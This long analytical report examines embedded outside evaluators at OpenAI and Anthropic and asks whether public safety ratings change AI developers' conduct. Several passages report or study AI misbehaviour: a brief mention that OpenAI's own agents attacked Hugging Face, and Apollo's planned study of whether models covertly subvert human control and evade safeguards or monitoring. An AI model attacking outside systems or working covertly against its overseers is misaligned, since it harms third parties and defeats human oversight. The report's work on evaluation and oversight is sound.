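Evaluators also can't force a company to act on their findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who also signed the letter, told Rubio-Licht that outside assessment could become "a checkbox exercise". To avoid that, she wanted measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix deficiencies. Some of this would need legislation. OpenAI was by then backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require frontier labs to embed outside evaluators.

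### The dispute over who controls publication

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. Accenture has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025, so the choice fits badly with the letter's condition on evaluators' other business.

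OpenAI published its own principles the same month. In Reuters' summary, labs and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing and disclose methods and conflicts of interest, assessors should control their findings, and labs may protect sensitive information. Much of this resembles the letter, but agreeing on scope and access in advance is very different from having an employee's access. An evaluator with a fixed scope who sees something odd in a project may have to negotiate before asking about it, whereas an employee can usually just ask.

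Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. One of the sources said the companies were discussing having lab employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

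A ban on working at two labs at once seems reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would remove one of the main advantages Apollo had claimed for outsiders and leave each organisation dependent on a single lab. Observers would make it harder for staff to speak candidly.

The same two people said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of these people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

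Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models work and the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it would redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

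OpenAI's answer improved on its earlier terms, which required its approval of the whole publication. Anthropic's answer was better for established evaluators and worse for new ones. A right to remove confidential information would deal with accidental leaks, which may be more likely with an unfamiliar firm. A right to approve the whole report also lets the company object to the conclusions. It is unclear whether Anthropic counts Faculty as new.

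### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the same time, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately while collaborating with outsiders on safety.

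About a week later the three wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they do not believe they acted outside the mandates of their jobs. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models monitorable, meaning that people can follow their reasoning well enough to notice problems. He says that senior staff supported this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove that access. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

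Outsiders can't tell from this whether the dismissals were fair. The researchers have an obvious interest in their own version, and OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish. The letter's three recommendations don't depend on who was right: OpenAI should keep its September promise on embedded evaluators and not use the firings as a pretext for dropping it; preserve the monitorability of its models; and keep safety research open to discussion with outsiders, setting out clearly how employees may work with them.

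The researchers feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR or give evaluators much more limited access. OpenAI continued the work, but the access turned out to be limited. The dismissals may not have caused the limits. Balesni later wrote that outside auditors were already haggling with OpenAI over small improvements in access during the week he left. He had asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The dismissals could still affect the evaluations, because an employee who has seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders will probably be more careful about what to tell an evaluator.

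### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | Length and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Relevant code and data, records of training runs, intermediate checkpoints | Six people for four months; two public reports |
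| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | One run in the first phase; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents | Six weeks from early December; one public report; about eight more weeks intended for early 2027 |
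| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Most of this goes far beyond what evaluators had in June, when METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol through an API, which let it send the model requests from outside. Apollo can now compare versions of a model from different points in its training and look at what the training rewarded, which is the kind of evidence Apollo had said outsiders needed.

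Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions that Apollo will examine using the claim-based approach: whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI may withhold information because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

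OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. These rules protect the public from office rumours but make it hard for one worried employee to get a warning into a report.

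Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most informative account of any of the contracts. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Transluce also may not publish results on internal-only models.

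That last restriction undercuts one of the main reasons for embedding evaluators: learning about models before release. The OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee will get the full report, including those results, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly. This is a safeguard only if the committee has enough resources and is willing to act against the company's management.

### Whether this is employee-level access

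Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report published by Boise State Public Radio. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and she thought only two of the four organisations could really talk to employees. She argued that these conversations matter because employees can tell evaluators what they have missed.

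Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that the company can set different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. METR's case supports the complaint about scope. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, with access to code and infrastructure similar to that of an employee studying such questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz adds that METR also asked to analyse internal incidents.

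Mowshowitz's most important criticism is that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Amodei had named such checks as a main purpose of embedding evaluators, and public documents rarely show whether a developer follows its rules. A six-week review of alignment tests may produce excellent research without showing whether OpenAI ignored a warning from those tests.

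Goodfire's work fits the idea of independent evaluation least well, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but it is also partly a supplier to OpenAI because it helps debug the lab's training.

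Nathan Calvin of Encode thought METR's assignment was extremely narrow, but he considered the collaborations reasonable and a good first step. Korbak was harsher, calling Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to "quietly walk back".

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, wrote that the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

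OpenAI is right that the industry has no agreed or binding standard, although by September the AI Evaluator Forum had published the letter and AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document its terms. But OpenAI didn't need an industry standard to keep Altman's promise, because it knows what its own employees can see. It could have published a list of what an employee in a comparable safety job can use, marked which of those things evaluators can't use, and given a reason for each difference. Some of the reasons would probably be good, since Slack, for instance, contains personal and legal matters, and few employees can read every channel.

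The latest report, from 4 December, suggests that these limits may affect the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) says Nightingale researchers think Apollo may be unable to determine definitively whether models can act against users and whether safeguards would detect it. This is a prediction, as the work is unfinished. Transluce's six weeks run into January, so its report can't settle the matter before then.

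### What public pressure can take credit for

Public pressure had little direct role in the original pledges. The open letter came six days after them, so it can't have caused them. METR and others had argued since at least January 2025 that testing models shortly before release was not enough, but the labs had not given evaluators access on anything like these terms. The Hugging Face attack explains the change much better. It gave OpenAI an urgent need to show that outsiders could check its work, and the investigation that followed provided an example of how they might do it.

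Altman also had a rival's promise to match, and he matched it within a day. The coming share sales gave both companies a reason to look careful but also made their secrets more valuable. This may partly explain why they promised openness in September and then sought control over publication in October. Staff pressure may also have contributed, since 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each factor mattered.

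The White House Accord of 29 September came after the pledges too, but it may have affected how OpenAI carried them out. It calls for independent evaluation without saying how evaluators should work, so it is much easier to satisfy than Altman's promise. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the November agreements support its commitments under the accord. ITPro reads too much into this statement by treating it as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI mentioned the accord and not Altman's pledge, and suspected that the company was replacing a strong commitment with a weaker one. California also sued OpenAI in the week the agreements were announced, but the lawsuit doesn't explain them because they had been under discussion since at least early October.

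The case that public pressure made a difference is stronger for some of the contract terms. A year earlier, OpenAI's contracts made their own terms confidential. Now Apollo and Transluce can explain their limits publicly, and Transluce can report each refusal of access. These rights closely match the letter's third condition, and people from Transluce had signed the letter. But evaluators negotiated the contracts, and METR had disclosed some of its terms before September, so the public campaign may only have strengthened the evaluators' bargaining position. The same caution applies to Anthropic's apparent shift between 5 and 8 October.

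Critics did not get the access they wanted, despite a clear promise from OpenAI's chief executive, a list of conditions with well-known supporters, and wide press coverage. They did make the shortfall easy to see, because without Altman's phrase and the letter, readers in November could easily have taken "deep access" for everything OpenAI had promised.

### The letter's conditions at OpenAI and Anthropic

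The marks below cover the terms known by early December 2026, not the quality of the evaluators' work. Anthropic's marks are based mainly on what the company told Reuters in October.

| Condition | OpenAI | Evidence | Anthropic | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence and editorial control | Partly met | Transluce controls its report and takes no payment; OpenAI approves its staff; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Partly met | Known evaluators control what they publish, by Anthropic's account; it can approve new firms' reports; Faculty's parent does business with Anthropic |
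| Several organisations and viewpoints | Partly met | Four organisations, but all work on alignment and safeguards, not on biological or other misuse | Unknown | Anthropic has named Faculty and was in talks with others |
| Transparency | Partly met | Apollo and Transluce can explain their limits; Transluce can go to the board's safety committee; redactions can cover any non-public information, and results on internal-only models stay private | Unknown | Amodei promised publication without editorial control; Faculty's reporting terms were still undecided in September |
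| Protection from retaliation | Unknown | OpenAI may not withhold data from Apollo merely because it is unfavourable; no known protection from lawsuits or guarantee of future funding | Unknown | No known terms |
| Access equal to that of senior risk staff | Unmet | Limited models, data and periods; approved contacts only at Apollo; no Slack; Transluce says its access is not employee-like | Unknown | Amodei promised employee-like access; Faculty's access was still undecided in September |

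## Whether the pressure changes what developers do

OpenAI admitted outside evaluators after an attack by its own agents, a promise by its chief executive, an open letter from critics and a petition by its staff. Nobody outside the company can say which of these mattered most, and most other changes that campaigners would like credit for are just as hard to attribute. A public demand could affect a company's decision by several routes, and it helps to consider these first because each would produce a different pattern of change.

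### Five routes from a demand to a decision

Without legal force, a demand has to work through someone the company needs, or through its wish to beat its rivals.

Public pressure might work through a lab's staff, because labs compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom joined because of safety. If it does, labs that recruit such people should respond more than labs that don't, and they should change their practices as well as their documents, since employees can see whether anyone follows a new policy. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed Pacing the Frontier showed that staff will push their employer, but not that the company gave way because of them.

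If public pressure works through customers, companies that sell mainly to other businesses should respond most, because large buyers ask their suppliers difficult questions. The Foundation Model Transparency Index fits this prediction. Wan and colleagues found that its three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all focused on business customers. But these companies might have been open without any index, because openness helps them sell.

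Pressure through investors should be strongest just before a company raises money. The best-known attempt was the MisAnthropic statement, and Anthropic completed the largest share offering on record the next day, which is discouraging for campaigners. A smaller company that struggled to raise money might have reacted differently.

If lawmakers turn a demand into a legal duty, all the companies the law covers will probably change at about the same time, whatever their rank, and most will probably stop at the legal minimum. Wan and colleagues report that the EU AI Act's transparency requirements and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, both drew on the first edition of their index. This is their own account of their influence, but anyone can compare the index with the text of the Act and the bill.

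People who publish ratings mostly hope that companies will compete to improve their scores. When the transparency index began in 2023, one of its leaders, Rishi Bommasani, hoped that companies would be motivated to improve by seeing how they compared with competitors, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. If he was right, companies should improve on whatever the rating counts and neglect the rest. They should also try hardest when a rival is just ahead or when they are close to last place. The five large developers in the middle of the 2025 ranking partly fit this pattern, since they seem to want to avoid the bottom but not to care much about reaching the top.

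### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has graded developers four times, starting with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
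| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

The six companies graded every time averaged 1.25 in the first edition, then 1.57, 1.74 and 1.63 in the next three. That looks like moderate progress followed by a small setback. The average for all companies barely rose, from 1.25 to 1.27, because the institute kept adding companies that scored badly.

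The institute also changed how it measured.

| Edition | Indicators | Companies | Reviewers | Companies that answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 42 | 6 | 7 | xAI, Zhipu AI |
| July 2025 | 33 | 7 | 6 | OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu AI |
| December 2025 | 35 | 8 | 8 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai |
| July 2026 | 37 | 9 | 7 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai |

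The July 2025 figure comes from the institute's web page. The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of the same edition, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), gives 34 indicators. Only four reviewers, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell, served on all four panels.

The six companies' average rose most between the first two editions, when the measurement also changed most. The institute dropped indicators such as carbon offsets, and two of the seven reviewers left. OpenAI gained the most, 0.78 points. It had refused to take part in the first survey but answered the second, and its grade for transparency and communication (later renamed information sharing) rose from a D- to a B.

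The first edition lowered companies' grade in that domain by one step if they did not engage with the survey. A step is worth about 0.3 points in one of six domains, or 0.05 points overall, so the penalty explains little of OpenAI's gain. OpenAI's survey answers may have helped more by giving reviewers evidence they had lacked. But answering does not guarantee a better grade. Zhipu AI answered both surveys, and its score fell from 1.11 to 0.62.

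Between the last two editions, seven of the eight companies graded both times lost points. The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, explain only part of the decline, because both belong to the domain on current harms. In risk assessment, which kept the same six indicators, six of the eight companies received a lower letter grade. Anthropic and OpenAI fell from a B to a C+, and DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud fell from a D to an F.

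It seems unlikely that six companies all became worse at assessing risk in the same seven months. Reviewers may have expected more because the models had become more dangerous. Two reviewers had also left the panel and one had joined. The new survey asked companies about their financial and other ties to outside testers, which may have made some of the testing look less independent. Whatever the reason, the scores can move by a few tenths of a point even when companies' conduct does not change. Most of the movements someone might attribute to public pressure are no bigger than that.

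#### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth is the best sign that the Index influences developers. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked Meta to improve its risk assessments, strengthen its internal governance, disclose more in its model cards and complete the survey. By July, Meta had completed the survey, named eight outside organisations that had tested its new model, and replaced its safety framework. Its grades rose in four of the six domains.

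Meta's change in rank is weaker evidence than its gain of 0.22 points, because it would have come fourth in July 2026 even with its old score of 1.10, after xAI and Z.ai both fell below that. No other company's score rose in that edition. But Meta also had other reasons to revise its safety policies, since it was launching a new model, Muse Spark, and legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe.

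xAI is difficult to reconcile with the idea that companies compete for rank. It was the highest-placed company below the leading three in July and December 2025, so it had something to defend. It then failed to return the survey for the first time, and its overall score fell by 0.52 points. Its grade for information sharing went from a C to a D, and its grade for governance from a D to an F. Some of the fall may reflect missing answers rather than worse safety. But a company that wanted to keep fourth place would presumably have filled in a questionnaire it had already filled in three times.

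### The transparency index rose, then fell

The transparency index has had three editions, all scored out of 100.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | Indicators | Who gathered the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original list | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same list | The companies, in reports they submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Revised list | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

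The rise in 2024 is the clearest case of an AI rating changing what companies did. For that edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports instead of relying on what was already public. Companies disclosed new information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators each. They wrote these reports for the index, so they probably would not have published the information in that form otherwise. Several companies also set up internal processes to prepare their reports.

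Some of the new information was modest, such as several companies' clarification that they had not used human labour to create training data. Others revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their main models, which outsiders had wanted to know.

The effect didn't last at every company. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM notes that the researchers made several indicators stricter in that time, which can explain some of the fall in the average score but not why AI21 Labs stopped disclosing those figures. Fewer companies were also willing to write their own reports.

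The individual scores moved in very different directions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |

AI21 Labs, which like Amazon had been near the bottom in the first edition, rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025. Of the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI scored highest in the first and lowest in 2025. One explanation is that low scores embarrass companies into improving and high scores let them relax. Another is regression to the mean. An unusually low or high score is partly luck, such as a document the researchers missed, so the next score tends to be closer to average. Luck could hardly explain AI21 Labs' 41-point gain, but it may have contributed to several of the smaller changes.

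Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how far each company chooses to prioritise it, and less on industry-wide incentives. The 2025 scores, which ranged from 14 to 95, support this. Public scoring puts some pressure on every company, but that pressure seems weak compared with the differences in their priorities.

Whether Meta appears to respond to pressure depends on which rating is used. Its score on the AI Safety Index doubled between December 2024 and July 2026, but its transparency score roughly halved between May 2024 and December 2025.

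### What happened to particular requests

Scores combine many practices, so tracking individual requests across editions of the AI Safety Index is more informative. The requests about whistleblowing have the most interesting history.

#### Whistleblowing policies

A whistleblowing policy sets out how employees can report a danger and how the company will protect them if they do. Publishing it lets outsiders judge whether the protection is adequate. As of July 2025, OpenAI was the only one of seven companies that had published its full policy, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI published it only after the press revealed that the policy contained very restrictive non-disparagement clauses.

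After OpenAI's disclosure, the institute told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish their full policies "to match OpenAI's transparency standard". The request was well made because it specified an action and a standard that anyone could look up, and the companies could hardly call it unrealistic when a competitor had already done it.

By early November 2025, Anthropic had shared more details about its policy and promised to release a public version soon, and Google DeepMind had also shared details. Both companies had answered the institute's survey, which the institute publishes in full. Of the survey's 34 questions, 16 were about whistleblowing. Google DeepMind's governance grade rose from a D to a C-, although the institute had removed an indicator from that domain in the meantime. xAI had also answered the survey, but its governance grade fell.

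The new details probably came out partly because the survey asked for them. It is harder to tell why Anthropic promised a public policy. It may have wanted to meet the Index's standard or avoid the bad press OpenAI received, or its own staff may have asked for the change. Anthropic's lawyers were also probably already reviewing documents of this kind, because California's transparency law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026. More than one of these explanations could be true, and the sequence of events doesn't strongly favour any of them.

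OpenAI's disclosure is easier to explain, because it followed a specific exposure and the clauses were embarrassing in themselves. An accusation seems to have moved OpenAI to act, and a recommendation then pressed the other companies by pointing to OpenAI's response. The accusation and the recommendation achieved more together than either would have alone.

A published policy doesn't necessarily protect anyone. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute said Meta's policy had reasonable scores for quality, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. The institute was also still telling Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to set up and publicise a policy, seven months after first asking.

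#### The survey, the missing framework and lobbying

In December 2025 the institute asked Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, in nearly the same words, to complete its survey. Of the three, only Meta did. Answering a questionnaire takes little effort, so a company's response mainly shows whether it cares at all about its standing with the institute. Meta competes directly with three American companies that had already answered, while DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are accountable mainly to regulators in China.

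The institute presented the survey's success as favorably as it could. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part "for the first time". No earlier edition had included as many as five, but only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new participants. When Meta joined in the next edition, xAI dropped out, so the number stayed at five.

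Z.ai has answered every survey but ignored the advice. In July 2025 the institute told it to publish the safety framework it had promised in Seoul, and repeated the request in December 2025 and July 2026, without result. In December the institute also reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risks. The following July it again gave Z.ai a failing grade in that domain, and described the company's policy of deferring entirely to government guidance as "complete passivity".

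Developers have been least responsive to requests that threaten their interests. In December 2025 the institute asked OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reduce their lobbying against state laws on AI safety. In July 2026 it was still asking both to align their policy positions with their stated commitments. OpenAI did call for binding national rules that September, but by then its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which changed the politics far more than a scorecard recommendation could have.

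These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that companies respond more readily to requests that require little sacrifice. The institute has found it easier to get a company to describe a policy than to get it to give something up.

### Ratings in other industries

Researchers have studied corporate ratings for much longer outside AI. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, examined environmental ratings that show investors which companies are socially responsible and which to avoid. They expected poorly rated companies to respond most, particularly those that could improve at low cost or had more to gain. The results supported this. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than others did.

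A poor rating gives a company a reason to act that a good one does not. But companies with poor ratings also tend to have more obvious problems, and they would probably fix some of these anyway. A convincing study therefore has to compare poorly rated companies with similar ones that were not rated.

In 2015 Sharkey and Bromley asked whether ratings also affect companies indirectly, through their competitors. They used environmental ratings from KLD, a pioneer of ratings for socially responsible investors, partly because earlier research had linked such ratings to companies' behaviour. According to Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters*, they measured how many pounds of toxic emissions each company released per year, both for companies that KLD began rating between 2001 and 2004 and for companies that remained unrated throughout. The industries included chemicals, mining, electricity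 and waste treatment.

Rated companies changed their behaviour regardless of the rating they received. Some unrated companies also changed theirs as KLD rated more of their competitors, perhaps because their managers expected to be rated next. Unrated companies responded this way only in highly regulated industries.

The two studies differ on whether companies respond to a bad rating or simply to being watched. If it's the rating, the institute should focus on how harshly and accurately it grades AI companies; otherwise, it should focus more on how many it covers. Mistral will be a small test of both explanations, since it joined the Index in last place in July 2026 and should improve by the next edition under either one.

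#### How far the comparison carries

Neither study is much help in predicting how large the effect would be in AI. The pollution researchers could follow a large number of companies for several years, while the AI Safety Index covers nine. They could also measure emissions in pounds, separately from the rating. AI safety has no comparable measure, and the evidence reviewers use to grade a company is often the same evidence someone would use to judge whether it had improved.

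Another difference is that investors used KLD's ratings to choose shares, so a bad rating could affect who was willing to own a company. No large group of investors is known to choose AI companies by their safety grades, and most developers in the Index have been able to raise money whatever their grades.

The finding about regulation applies better to AI developers. Managers in a heavily regulated industry have more reason to expect that a bad rating will attract an inspector. AI developers had few binding duties in 2024 and 2025, which may be one reason the early ratings achieved so little. If this is right, ratings should start to work better now that California and the EU have rules and regulators can ask questions. The finding also partly answers the worry that public pressure distracts from legislation, because it suggests that pressure works best alongside legislation.

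Chatterji and Toffel's point about cheap improvements also applies to AI developers, but it is less encouraging in their case. The cheapest improvement for a developer is usually to write a better document, whereas a factory's might still be a real cut in pollution.

### Evidence that the pressure does little

#### Companies weakened promises while raters were watching

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all loosened their pause commitments during the period covered by the four editions. The institute had already reported in July 2025 that companies had abandoned earlier voluntary commitments. Public grades did not preserve the pause commitments, which critics care about most, so it is fair to question whether grades can preserve other commitments.

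The grades themselves make this worse. These are the companies' grades for safety frameworks before and after the changes of early 2026.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change to its framework in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Dropped its unilateral pause commitment |
| Meta | D+ | C- | New framework with a weaker promise to stop |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | – |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | – |

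Anthropic and Meta got better grades in this domain after weakening their promises. The reviewers strongly objected to the changes, but they also had to grade the rest of the frameworks, and both frameworks had become more detailed. The reviewers may have been right that the additions outweighed the loss. But a company that cared only about its grade would conclude that it can drop a demanding promise if it writes more about everything else.

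The companies might have retreated further if nobody had been watching, as defenders of the Index can argue. Google DeepMind, for example, could have deleted its pause conditions instead of making them depend on its rivals. But no amount of retreat could disprove this argument, so it isn't evidence that the pressure worked.

#### Deadlines explain some of the timing

Many of the improvements came close to a deadline. When the institute finished collecting evidence for the first edition, on 27 November 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks. Meta published one and xAI released a draft by early 2025, around the deadline they had agreed to in Seoul. The first Index also came out in that period, but the companies had accepted the deadline before the Index existed.

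The institute gives a similar explanation for 2026, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. California's law had been in force since January, New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect the following January, and the European Commission was about to gain the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. A company preparing for three sets of rules would probably have rewritten its framework even if no one had published a scorecard.

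The law doesn't fully explain what developers do either. Mistral is based in the EU, where duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but it still had no safety framework in July 2026. The duties may not have required Mistral to have one, or the company may have been waiting until they became enforceable.

A change in a developer's practices can also result from both law and public pressure. If lawmakers took a requirement from a scorecard, the scorecard contributed to whatever companies did to comply. It is hard to tell when this happened, because scorecards also take their indicators from draft laws, voluntary commitments and the EU's code of practice.

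#### Better documents, with no sign of safer models

The strongest reason to doubt that the pressure works is that companies may be improving only what reviewers read. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI's overall score rose from 2.10 to 2.31, while its grade for current harms fell from a B to a C-. Cumming attributes much of the decline in scores for current harms to incidents involving ChatGPT, and the institute asked OpenAI to do more to prevent psychosis and suicide among its users. Meta's grade for current harms fell from a D+ to a D- in July 2026, but its grades improved in the four domains that depend most on policies and disclosures.

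The institute changed the indicators for current harms each time, so these figures need some caution. They still fit what a sceptic would expect, because current harms is the domain that relies most on model tests and reports of actual incidents, and the one where a company gains least by writing a policy.

Better documents still help outsiders and regulators catch broken promises, and a published whistleblowing policy may help an employee who reports a danger. But these benefits depend on someone using the documents, and a rise in a company's score doesn't show that anyone has used them.

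### A study that could separate the causes

The easiest useful study would check whether the reviewers' standards have changed. The institute could take the evidence it has published with each edition, remove the dates and as many other clues to its age as possible, and ask one panel to grade old and new evidence mixed together. If the panel gave the December 2025 evidence on risk assessment the same low grades as the July 2026 evidence, the fall in grades between those editions came from a change in the reviewers' standards, not in the companies' practices. The test wouldn't be perfectly blind, because experts would recognise some of the models, but it would need no cooperation from developers.

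Finding out whether requests cause changes would take an experiment. Before its next edition, the institute could write, for each of its nine companies, eight specific requests that outsiders could check. It would publish four of each company's requests, chosen at random, and give the other four to an independent researcher to keep secret. A year later, people who didn't know which requests had been public would check how many of each kind the companies had carried out.

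The institute already limits itself to three or four requests per company, so it would lose little by holding some back. It shouldn't hold back urgent requests, because raising a serious danger matters more than getting a cleaner comparison.

This experiment would compare 36 published requests with 36 secret ones. Suppose companies carried out 15% of the secret requests for reasons of their own. The experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, at the usual 5% significance level, if publication raised the rate to about 44%. If the institute repeated the experiment over four editions, a rise to about 28% would be enough. Both figures assume that a company decides on each request separately, but a company that ignores one request probably ignores others, so the real study would need to be larger.

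The same design could help separate the effects of publicity from those of law. Some of the requests should cover practices that a new law will soon require, and others should go beyond any law. If legal deadlines explain most changes, companies will adopt the required practices at about the same rate whether or not the institute has published its requests for them, and do little about the rest. If publicity matters, companies will adopt more of the practices in published requests than in unpublished ones, in both groups. A larger version could send a third set of requests to companies privately, which would show whether public requests have more effect than private ones.

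Researchers also need a way to measure conduct for each request that doesn't rely on the company's own documents. They could test the released model themselves for a request about misuse, and for a whistleblowing policy they could survey employees anonymously about whether they know the policy and would dare to use it. If companies published what the institute asked for but the results of these checks stayed the same, the sceptics would be right that pressure improves only what companies put in writing.

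Spillovers would be the hardest problem. Anthropic can read what the institute asks of OpenAI and act on it too, as some unrated polluters seem to have done when their competitors got ratings. That would make publication look less effective than it is. The institute could reduce the problem by keeping a few requests secret from every company and recording how often a company carries out a request addressed to a rival.
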